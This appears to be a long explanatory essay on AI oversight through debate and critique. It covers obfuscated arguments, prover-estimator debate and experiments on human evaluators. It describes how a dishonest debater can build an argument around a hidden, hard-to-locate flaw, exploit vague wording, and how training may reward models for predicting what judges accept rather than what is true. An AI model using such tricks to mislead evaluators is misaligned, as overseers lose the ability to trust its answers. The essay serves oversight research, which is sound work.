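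So whether a short certificate exists depends partly on what the policy must submit. A critic who can find nothing to point to in a bare answer might be able to refute it in seconds if the working is attached. Requiring the working won't let the evaluator catch every false "satisfiable", because a calculation that rules out all assignments may be too long for anyone to write down. It also doesn't help if the policy carries out a bad method flawlessly, because the critic would then have to object to the choice of method, and that objection may have no simple check.

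Human oversight also requires a person who can judge the disputed step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one question at a time. In its example, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. For each study, the system predicts whether a human expert would find a clear methodological flaw. Checking every prediction would take as much work as doing the review by hand. If a critic instead names one prediction it considers wrong, an expert needs to examine only that study.

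*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that any reasoning by an AI system should have a version in steps that people can judge, because human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations. Under a widely held hypothesis, any computation can be translated into another form with at most a polynomial increase in length. But even a polynomial increase can make the translation too long to use. If the human version is the square of the original length, a million steps become a trillion, and the policy can't write them all out. People then can't confirm the flaw in practice, even though they could in theory. The critic also has to find the faulty step, which may take more computing power than it has.

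Treating people as a black box also helps explain why these schemes use two opposing models. In an ordinary interactive proof, a checker that asks random questions can settle any PSPACE question with a single untrusted prover. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the proof of this result does not relativize, meaning it no longer works if the checker and prover can both consult an arbitrary oracle. Cross-examination avoids this problem because its judge asks the oracle about one disputed step and doesn't need to know how the oracle works.

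### Replacing the algorithm with a person

The certificate model is most useful for flaws that take too long to demonstrate, and much less useful for flaws with a short demonstration that the evaluator can't understand. The formulas would still hold if we defined $V$ as whatever a certain person accepts within an hour. But the theorems about certificates concern length and computing time, so we can't use them to predict which ideas that person will grasp.

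A computer can use a certificate that is too long for a person to check. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a proof by Anthropic's models runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person who spent ten seconds on each line would need about 24 years of full-time work, and might still not know why the proof works.

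Even an expert may be unable to follow a proof that a computer can check. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof of the unique games conjecture, a central problem in complexity theory, that also came with a Lean certificate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years working towards a proof, found the accompanying paper impossible to read without AI help. Both examples are certificates for true claims, but a critic could support an objection in the same way. The evaluator would then rely on the checking program and on the Lean statement matching the intended claim.

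A person can sometimes check a step in an argument without understanding its subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long that has narrowed to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A reader who doesn't know these terms may still see from the form of the argument that the conclusion follows from its three premises. But the reader cannot check the premises, and depends on one of the debaters to object if any of them is false.

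The theorems also allow more freedom in choosing the judge than developers have. Irving and colleagues prove that for any PSPACE problem, there is a polynomial-time judge for which debate gives the right answer, but the judge may be a different algorithm for each problem. Developers can train and instruct people, but they can't replace human judgement with whatever procedure the problem requires.

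A person also cannot match the algorithm's reliability. The model assumes that $V$ never accepts a false critique, and even rare exceptions matter a great deal when the critic can search for them. Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts one in a million false critiques of a sound answer. A critic that tries one at random will almost certainly fail, but a critic that can search through a billion and predict the evaluator's reactions should find about a thousand that work. Overlooking a true critique is less serious if the evaluator's lapse is momentary, since the critic can rephrase the critique and needs to succeed only once. If the evaluator lacks a necessary concept, however, every phrasing may fail unless the critic can teach that concept.

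Prior beliefs can have the same effect as a missing concept. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If the policy opens with a falsehood that the evaluator believes, perhaps no reply will change the evaluator's mind. Irving and colleagues think debate works well if judges meet some standard, but that it is an open question whether people do. Their suggested remedies include training judges, giving better ones more weight and taking a majority vote, though a vote would do little about a belief that most judges share.

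Complexity classes are also a poor guide to problems of a fixed size. They describe how work grows with the size of the problem, so "polynomial" includes tasks that no one could finish, such as sorting a trillion names by hand, while people solve small 3-SAT puzzles on paper. Fortnow similarly points out that P could differ from NP even though existing programs handle the cases that matter in practice. The lack of a general short refutation for "satisfiable" therefore means that no one can promise in advance that bugs in real software, or mistakes in real research, will be easy to demonstrate, but it doesn't show that they are hard to demonstrate.

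The phrase "for every $c$" assumes a critic that finds a certificate whenever one exists. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* adds that without the assumption of perfect play, debate reaches only the problems whose answers a person limited to polynomial time could verify.

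## Errors no one can confirm compared with errors no one can find

The assumption that a critic finds a certificate whenever one exists failed in some of the earliest practical tests of debate. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates in which people played every part. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how two debaters who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The team reasoned that if a layperson couldn't get reliable answers from two human experts this way, the method would probably also fail with AI models that know more than any person.

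### Debates about physics

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when an ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. Free-form debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

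Dishonest debaters dodged questions and exploited vague wording. In one debate, about an iceberg floating in a tub with an air bubble trapped in the ice, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and so the tub overflows. The claim that displacement increases is true only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but the overflow follows from that claim only if the term means the ice and the trapped air together. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step was under attack. The opponent could see the trick but couldn't reliably explain it to the judge in the 250 characters the rules allowed.

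The team made progress on this by having debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time and by letting each debater question an earlier copy of the other. The copy didn't know which half of the argument its opponent would attack, so it had to commit to one meaning. With human debaters, a teammate could stand in for the copy.

One problem remained after these changes. Under the rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. Their evidence is informal, since they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

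### Building an argument around a hidden flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for a debater who has to defend an answer that may be false:

1. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
2. Make sure the subclaim is strong enough to support the answer if the judge assumes it, even when it is false.
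3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend the subclaim in the same way, and keep going.

After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove the answer easily.

A version in formal logic shows why the opponent can't find the error. There, "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose the debater wants to establish a false claim F. The debater picks a claim A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. An opponent who knows that F is false therefore knows that one of the two assertions is wrong, but not which one.

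If the opponent challenges A, the debater picks another even-odds claim, B, and asserts

$$B \Rightarrow A \qquad \text{and} \qquad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$$

Together these prove A. If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and finding out which requires knowing whether B is true. The debater can split "A implies F" in the same way. Each round doubles the number of steps and still leaves exactly one false step. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and a judge who checked 100 of them at random would have about a 10% chance of including the false one.

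### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that its makers produced by multiplying two large primes, which they didn't publish. Finding those primes would take an enormous amount of computation. But there are fast tests that show a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can know that RSA-2048 has some. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate on whether it does:

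1. The honest debater runs a fast test T, which reports that the number has factors. To show that T is reliable, the debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies T is always right about such numbers.
2. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.
3. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to factor the number, because each correct choice would halve the range to search. The smaller prime is below $2^{1024}$, so about a thousand correct choices would pin it down.
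4. The dishonest debater makes the same complaint about the honest proof. One of its steps must be wrong, the debater insists, but it's impossible to say which.
5. The debaters expand one of the steps into smaller ones, and the same exchange happens again.

Whether a complicated argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater vouch for it and the other insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is dishonest, so the judge has to check a great many steps to tell the two apart. But a judge with the resources for that doesn't need a debate, because both sides could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them.

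Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might be able to persuade the judge that checking the proof about T is much easier than factoring, so a failure to find a mistake in the proof counts for more. They found it harder to draw this kind of distinction in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and dependent on nearly every step. One honest argument had about 30 steps when less than half of it had been written out. At the ends of its branches, the debaters' largest disagreement was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Even a judge who was 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74% sure that all were right.

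### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

The result that debate can settle any question in PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to P, people can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin is an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover who sends Arthur one short proof, and Arthur checks it with a fast algorithm that may make random choices. A yes-or-no question is in MA if it meets two conditions:

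- When the answer is yes, there is a proof that Arthur accepts with a probability of at least 2/3.
- When the answer is no, Arthur accepts any proof Merlin might send with a probability of at most 1/3.

Arthur can make mistakes as rare as he likes by repeating the check with new random choices. MA is therefore roughly NP with a checker who can toss coins. Merlin sends his whole argument at once, so he can't use one that is too long to write down, whereas the debaters counting primes could explore just a small part of a gigantic argument.

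A reader of *Debate update* suggested having both debaters write out a full argument in advance, in language the judge understands, so that each could quote the other's unsupported steps. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but can only handle problems in the complexity class MA. The argument could still be much too long for a person to follow unaided, but it would have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters.

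Barnes and Christiano make an exception for robust arguments, which fail only if many of their steps are wrong. Suppose a 1,024-step argument fails only if at least 200 steps are false. If 200 were false, ten random checks would find at least one of them about 89% of the time.

### Where the two problems differ

Obfuscated arguments and the verifiable-flaw ceiling both end with an evaluator who hears that something is wrong and can't confirm it. They differ in what the critic knows:

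| | Evaluator could confirm the flaw if shown it | Evaluator could not confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic can locate the flaw** | *Critique works.* Code depends on a library feature that the installed version lacks. | *The ceiling.* A debater switches between two meanings of "the iceberg", and the critic has 250 characters to explain it. |
| **Critic cannot locate the flaw** | *Obfuscated argument.* One of many ranges said to contain no factor of RSA-2048 does contain one. | *Both problems.* An explanation of a slinky's odd behaviour is wrong somewhere. |

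*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the library example. The author and the reviewer of a large code change narrow their dispute to which version of a library is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

In the physics debates, Barnes and colleagues had trouble with a question about slinkies because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation for what videos clearly showed. If a model had offered a false explanation, they might have been unable to find the error, and even if someone had found it, a layperson might not have recognised it as an error.

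In the RSA-2048 case, anyone with a computer could confirm the flaw by dividing by the missing factor and seeing no remainder. The only difficulty is finding the factor, so giving the critic more computing power would help. It would help much less in the iceberg case, where the critic has already found the flaw and needs more space, a better way of explaining it or a better-prepared judge. That flaw became easier to confirm when debaters could question earlier copies of each other.

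UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a draft of how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe, also treats these as separate requirements. It assumes that obfuscated arguments can't defeat the debate procedure and that human judgements are reliable enough to reward correct answers.

### How one problem turns into the other

Asking the critic for a simpler explanation may not be enough to help an evaluator who can't follow an expert objection, as Barnes and Christiano explain. They think human experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer much more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies this confidence and whose every step a layperson can check. Experts have concepts that make their arguments compact, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than because they could derive them from anything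 simpler.

Suppose a critic has a correct objection that takes 20 steps to explain to an expert. Each step relies on a concept that takes 50 simpler steps to justify, and each of those takes 50 more before a layperson can follow it, so the full argument has 50,000 steps. A layperson could confirm any one of them but won't check them all. A dishonest critic could also write 50,000 plausible steps against a sound answer. If only one were false, an evaluator who checked 500 at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. Even a policy that correctly judges its own answer to be sound might not be able to find the false step.

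The critic has replaced an objection that the evaluator can't understand with one that may contain errors nobody can find. Even an honest critic may be unable to find them. It can see from its expert concepts that the objection is right, but those concepts may not help it find a slip in the layperson's version, which has a very different structure. If they do help, the critic still has to convince the evaluator that it would have noticed a slip. One reply in the discussion of *Debate update* mentions experts who have solved many physics problems and feel that a certain approach will get messy. That feeling may be good evidence that an argument is flawed, but it is hard to defend in a debate.

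Some knowledge may have no usable step-by-step version. UK AISI raises the possibility that people or models can know some truths only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. Translation is a likely case. A model that learned two languages without seeing any translated text might know what a sentence means but have no compact argument for it.

### Prover-estimator debate

One early idea for handling obfuscated arguments was to test whether the policy can do what it claims. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the critic multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the policy whether the product has a factor in some range. If the copy wrongly answers no, the critic reveals the factor, which shows that the policy's assurances can't be relied on. The critic must therefore create a problem whose solution it already knows and that the policy can't distinguish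 from a real one. This is infeasible for some problems, and the researchers couldn't make the idea work in general.

The main reply so far is prover-estimator debate. The prover plays the part of the policy. The estimator is a kind of critic, but it gives probabilities and doesn't have to name a flaw. A debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
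2. The prover breaks the claim down into a few subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including for each combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and announces whether the estimator's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

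In the final round, let $p$ be the estimator's probability and let $v$ be 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 otherwise. The prover earns

$$s\,(v - p)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. Earlier rounds use a similar score, which checks whether the probabilities for the subclaims fit the probability that the estimator had already given for the claim they support. Rewards grow from round to round, so an estimator that lies for several rounds loses more when it is finally caught than it gained before.

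Suppose the prover offers four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. In ordinary debate, the opponent would have to challenge one of them and would be wrong three times out of four. Here, the estimator can give each subclaim a 75% chance of being true while also reporting that they can't all be true. If the prover calls one estimate too low and a person then judges that subclaim, the prover gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, which averages to zero. Calling an estimate too high also averages zero. The prover can gain on average only if it knows more than the estimator about where the error is.

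Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a code change that puts all the logic into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer may know where they are. The reviewer will struggle to point to a bug but can still express doubt, and if that is all the review requires, the programmer then has to supply better evidence, such as tests.

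Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this procedure. Let $d$ be the number of levels of subclaims, and let $\rho$ measure how sensitive each claim is to errors in its subclaims. First, an honest prover that knows the answers to its own subclaims, and whose argument is stable enough, earns an average of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

against any estimator. Second, if a prover answers only a fraction $c$ of questions correctly, some estimator with comparable computing power can hold its average reward to

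$$\frac{c}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ can be made smaller by giving the estimator more computing power. A prover that is right more often can therefore earn more. This is a result about averages, so it doesn't guarantee that the judge reaches the right verdict in every debate.

### What stability costs

An argument has stability $\rho$ if its conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of changing when each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong. Suppose every claim rests on four subclaims over ten levels, which makes about a million claims at the lowest level. If all four subclaims have to be true each time, $\rho$ is 4, and training needs on the order of a million debates to produce a useful signal, which is no better than checking everything. If any three of the four are enough, $\rho$ is 2, and training needs about a thousand debates.

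The procedure thus favours arguments with more evidence than they need, such as a claim that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do. It suits mathematical proofs poorly, because a single false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to supply computer-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. The procedure rejects unstable true arguments along with false ones. The researchers regard this as erring on the side of safety, since stability affects how many true answers the method can use but isn't needed to stop false ones from winning.

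In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was to tell a certain kind of honest argument from a dishonest one. Rejecting both kinds avoids being fooled but doesn't tell them apart, and Barnes doesn't think the new procedure solves the examples in *Debate update*. Barnes seems right, and the later correction to the paper's definition of stability doesn't change this. The honest physics arguments depended on nearly every step, which makes $\rho$ large.

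Barnes also gave reasons the problem might be smaller than it looked in 2020. The recipe for building obfuscated arguments may not work for every claim. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that enough independent evidence makes an argument stable, but someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent, which can be hard, as with the ten papers on scheming that all relied on one theory.

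The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for constructing one requires the true answers, so nobody can use it in practice. The bound on the estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. Irving notes that the two sides need similar knowledge, because a stronger prover could steer the debate in ways that a weaker estimator couldn't defend against.

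Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried without success to train small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play the prover and the estimator in debates about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% in the main run, the prover hardly changed its behaviour, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, but models this small may have been too weak for the task. The debates were shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the experiment doesn't test the protection the procedure is meant to provide.

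### Why the ceiling remains

Prover-estimator debate could help with some flaws above the ceiling. If an expert's objection has a long but stable version that laypeople can follow, a model could defend it as the prover, and the evaluator would have to judge only one small claim at the end. But the theorems treat the evaluator's judgement of that claim as the truth. If evaluators are consistently wrong about it, training can reward both models for learning the mistake.

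Suppose the last claim is false but nine in ten evaluators would accept it. An estimator that correctly gives it a probability of zero loses 0.9 points on average to a prover that calls the estimate too low, while one that answers 90% loses nothing on average. Training therefore rewards the estimator for predicting what evaluators will accept, just as it rewards an ordinary critic for raising objections they will accept.

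A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this kind of bias. Irving replied by imagining a debate without any shortcuts, in which people judge every branch of the argument. If their judgements are systematically biased, even this full debate can reach the wrong answer, and a procedure that faithfully reproduces its result with less human judging will be wrong too. Some procedures may withstand certain kinds of bias, but Irving called it a big issue that needs more work. Irving singled out automated safety research, which many organisations plan to supervise with methods like these, and where people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work.

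## What experiments with human evaluators have measured

Experiments can measure how often people accept what they should, and whether an AI critic helps them do so more often. Most of the evidence that critiques help comes from two OpenAI studies, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024. Later studies, most of which tested other kinds of AI help, have had mixed results.

### Finding faults in summaries

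Saunders and colleagues gave paid evaluators a passage of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens and a summary of what it said about one topic. The evaluators had to write down every fault they could find in the summary, with no time limit. Half of them also saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. This group could adopt any critique with a click and then edit its wording.

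The model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the others. For each question, one person wrote both an honest summary and a misleading one with a flaw they hoped others would miss. For instance, soldiers came to take a girl's father in one passage, but her mother in the misleading summary.

Evaluators given critiques reported about 50% more faults. On the model's own summaries, evaluators found something wrong in 54% of cases without critiques and 78% with them, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra faults were minor, often omissions, but evaluators also found more serious ones.

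Evaluators edited only 15% of the critiques they used, so these figures alone could mean that people accept whatever a model shows them. The misleading summaries provide a check because their writers had recorded the flaw they intended. Evaluators found that flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The researchers also judged whether the other objections were valid. The valid share was 71% with critiques and 73% without, while critiques raised the number of valid objections per summary from 0.62 to 0.96. Critiques therefore helped people find more real flaws without making them noticeably less careful.

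Even with the critiques, evaluators missed more than half of the intended flaws. The 45% figure doesn't separate flaws the critic failed to mention from flaws it correctly identified but evaluators passed over. The task was also fairly easy. In an earlier trial, people spent a little over six minutes on each summary whether or not they had eight critiques to read, so they didn't need the critic to make the work manageable. Saunders and colleagues warn that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks.

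### How much the critic leaves unsaid

Saunders and colleagues introduced the discriminator-critique gap to estimate how often a critic notices a flaw without explaining it. They compared the critic with a discriminator, which only has to say whether an answer is flawed. The same model played both parts:

1. The policy writes two answers to the same question.
2. The discriminator scores both, and the experimenters keep the answer that it thinks is less likely to be flawed.
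3. Separately, the critic writes one critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the experimenters keep the answer with the less serious flaw.
4. People rate the answers that each method kept. The gap is the amount by which the discriminator's choices are better.

On summaries, the discriminator's choices were better than the critic's. The gap stayed about the same across model sizes because larger models were better both at writing critiques and at recognising flawed answers. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer improved the critic's choices, but they still seemed worse than the discriminator's. Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques.

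The gap was instead negative on two artificial tasks, addition and multiple-choice reading comprehension. In both, a program with access to the right answers checked every critique. The program rejected any wrong guess the critic made about an error, but nothing corrected the discriminator's mistakes. A negative gap therefore doesn't prove that the critic explained every error the model could detect.

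The gap also doesn't capture the flaws that matter most for the ceiling. On summaries, people decide which answer is better, so avoiding a flaw that they can't recognise doesn't improve a discriminator's score. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluators might systematically miss flaws, which they call a large caveat. The artificial tasks avoid this problem because they have known answers, but the team deliberately chose tasks on which critiques are easier to check than answers.

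McAleese and colleagues studied the same gap for code. They trained discriminators to tell whether a contractor had put a bug into a program, then examined the 10% of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. The critics still caught the bug in about 54% of these cases. Because the discriminator missed so many bugs that critics could find, it is a poor measure of which bugs the model can detect. The team left the question to future work.

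### Reviewing code

The main experiments by McAleese and colleagues used code that ChatGPT had written in answer to real requests. Contractors typically spent about fifty minutes on each review and could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors had planted some of the bugs, and the rest were natural errors that an earlier contractor had caught.

Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the model's critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases with natural errors and in over 80% of cases with planted bugs. The model also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shorter human reviews, and then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library. Some of the bugs were also very hard to spot.

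A contractor who doesn't know a library may miss a bug that involves it, and may also struggle to confirm the bug after a critic points it out. The comparisons largely avoided this second difficulty because the contractors had a description of the known bug. Without one, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because contractors may be unable to check critiques that make "obscure claims". This is essentially the worry behind the ceiling, and it influenced the experiment's design before anyone could measure it.

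Contractors also wrote reviews starting from a draft that contained the critic's comments. They often deleted some of these comments and less often added their own. The resulting reviews covered serious problems more fully than those of unaided contractors, but no more fully than the critic's own. People mostly contributed by filtering, since the joint reviews had fewer petty complaints and invented bugs than the critic's. Such filtering is limited by how well people can confirm what the critic reports.

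This study's best-known result concerns answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Most were not code. When the critic reported a problem with one, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

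The comparison doesn't establish that people with a critic find four times as many flaws overall, because the first percentage covers only answers the critic had picked out. If the critic had reported problems with a quarter of all the "flawless" answers, for example, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, the same as for an unaided second look. The critic would still have saved people a great deal of work by showing them where to look. The contractors may also have been wrong to accept some of the critiques.

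### From finding flaws to choosing the right answer

Finding more flaws helps oversight only if it leads to better verdicts. Both OpenAI teams tried to measure verdicts directly, and neither found that the model's critiques clearly improved them.

Saunders and colleagues first asked evaluators to choose the better of two summaries. They treated the combined judgement of five unaided people as the right answer and tested whether critiques helped one person match it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the gains from the model's critiques were small and could have been due to chance. The team decided that this design needed too much work to show an effect and switched to counting faults.

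An appendix to the paper by McAleese and colleagues reports the other attempt, which used problems from programming competitions. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had twenty minutes to decide which was correct and couldn't run the code. The critiques produced no significant improvement.

This result is little help in judging whether people can confirm flaws, because the critic usually hadn't found the bug. McAleese and colleagues suspect the contest was uneven, since they sampled many solutions to get convincing ones but only one critique of each. The critic was also an early model of about GPT-4's size, and current models would probably catch far more of these bugs. Contractors would then have to judge correct objections to difficult programs by reading alone, which they never really had to do in this experiment.

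### People who check a model that is usually right

In practice, evaluators often know the model's answer and know that the model tends to be right. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) examines how this knowledge affects their judgement. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and give more weight to information that supports what one already believes.

They first reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a chatbot did better on hard multiple-choice questions than either people or the chatbot did alone. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. People did best when they sent none. This fits the earlier suggestion that people deferred to the model whenever they didn't know the answer. But they may also have talked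 for longer about harder questions, so the reanalysis weakens the case that cross-examination helped but doesn't prove that people deferred. Questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full, showed no such pattern.

The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes a preliminary experiment in which 192 people each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and could discuss them with GPT-3.5. The experimenters chose the questions so that the model's first answer was right on three of the four. People answered 55% correctly before the discussion and 69% after it, or 73% if they had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Always agreeing with the model's first answer would have scored 75%.

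Arguments for both sides did improve accuracy on questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. They also examined 72 cases in which a person answered correctly despite the model's wrong first answer. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the person noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilfully deceptive.

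The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with surgery now taking the place of medicine. For each question, they:

1. gave a probability for each of the two possible answers;
2. read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time";
3. gave new probabilities;
4. spent about twenty minutes researching the question online, without AI tools; and
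5. gave their final probabilities.

Half of them also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, one was about the exact meaning of the verb GPT-4 had chosen for "cry". The help made no significant difference. People who had it were right 73% of the time and those who didn't 74%, while GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. In the first of two waves, the people with help did slightly worse. In the second, when everyone earned a $15 bonus for each right answer, the two groups did about equally well.

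Ten more people worked without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. A group this small gives only a rough average, but two people in it scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. So at least some people could answer most of the questions by searching the web.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. One participant, who had used all the research questions, reported "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

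That reasoning is partly sound, because a failed search for errors is some evidence that there are none. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer, and their research would expose one in five wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. If they find nothing, they should become 79% sure. But because they would sometimes find the error, their average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 63%. In the experiment, it rose. People either gave too much weight to finding nothing or took support for some of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. Recchia and colleagues favour the second explanation. The web may also be misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

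Unlike critiques, the research questions suggested where an error might be without claiming that there was one. Experts reviewed the research questions written for the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong. They thought that only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, though each set contained at least one that would. The experiment therefore shows that laypeople with twenty minutes and mediocre hints often fail to find errors in specialist work. They might have done better if a critic had named the error. Recchia and colleagues also say that their results may not extend to stronger methods or to expert evaluators.

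### Evidence, verdicts and opposing arguments

The form of AI help can matter as much as its accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, researchers at Google DeepMind had people fact-check single sentences written by Gemini, the company's AI model. They focused on 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. The AI was right on about 60% of these, and people without help were right on 69%. The researchers then showed different groups of people different parts of the AI's work.

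Their accuracy improved significantly, to 73%, only when they saw the AI's search results and quotations from web pages without its reasoning or verdict. When they also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did much better than unaided people on sentences the AI had judged correctly but worse on those it had misjudged, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. People can defer to a verdict, whereas a quotation works somewhat like a certificate, because they can check whether it supports the sentence.

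Even the quotations stopped helping once people had more practice. In a later round, people working without the AI did considerably better than before, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A critic that helps beginners may be useless or harmful to experienced evaluators, so results from one group are weak evidence about the other.

The DeepMind team also showed people two complete arguments, one for each verdict. This made no difference to accuracy, and people may have ignored the arguments. A longer exchange did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a study of 507 decisions by non-experts about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements over three rounds, and each person judged a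 single debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to be wrong about how the United States regulated them.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while talking with a single adviser who argued for one side had no significant effect. This is good evidence that an opponent can help people correct a mistaken belief. But guessing between two statements would score 50%, so much of the improvement came from undoing false beliefs that many judges started with. Weaker AI models acting as judges mostly showed no comparable gain.

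Experts can also miss errors in an AI evaluator's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They changed their own ratings in response to the AI's in 17% of cases when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. Some experts would have already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change. Still, if experts rarely change their minds when the AI is right, better AI critics may not lead to better verdicts.

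### Who had already recognised the flaws

Each of these experiments needed some way to decide whether people were right:

| Experiment | What determined the right answer |
|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, misleading summaries | The flaw that the summary's author had planted, and the author's view of other objections |
| McAleese and colleagues, code reviews | Bugs that a contractor had planted or already found |
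| McAleese and colleagues, "flawless" answers | Whether a contractor accepted the critique |
| McAleese and colleagues, competition problems | A set of automatic tests |
| Recchia and colleagues | Answers that experts had verified |
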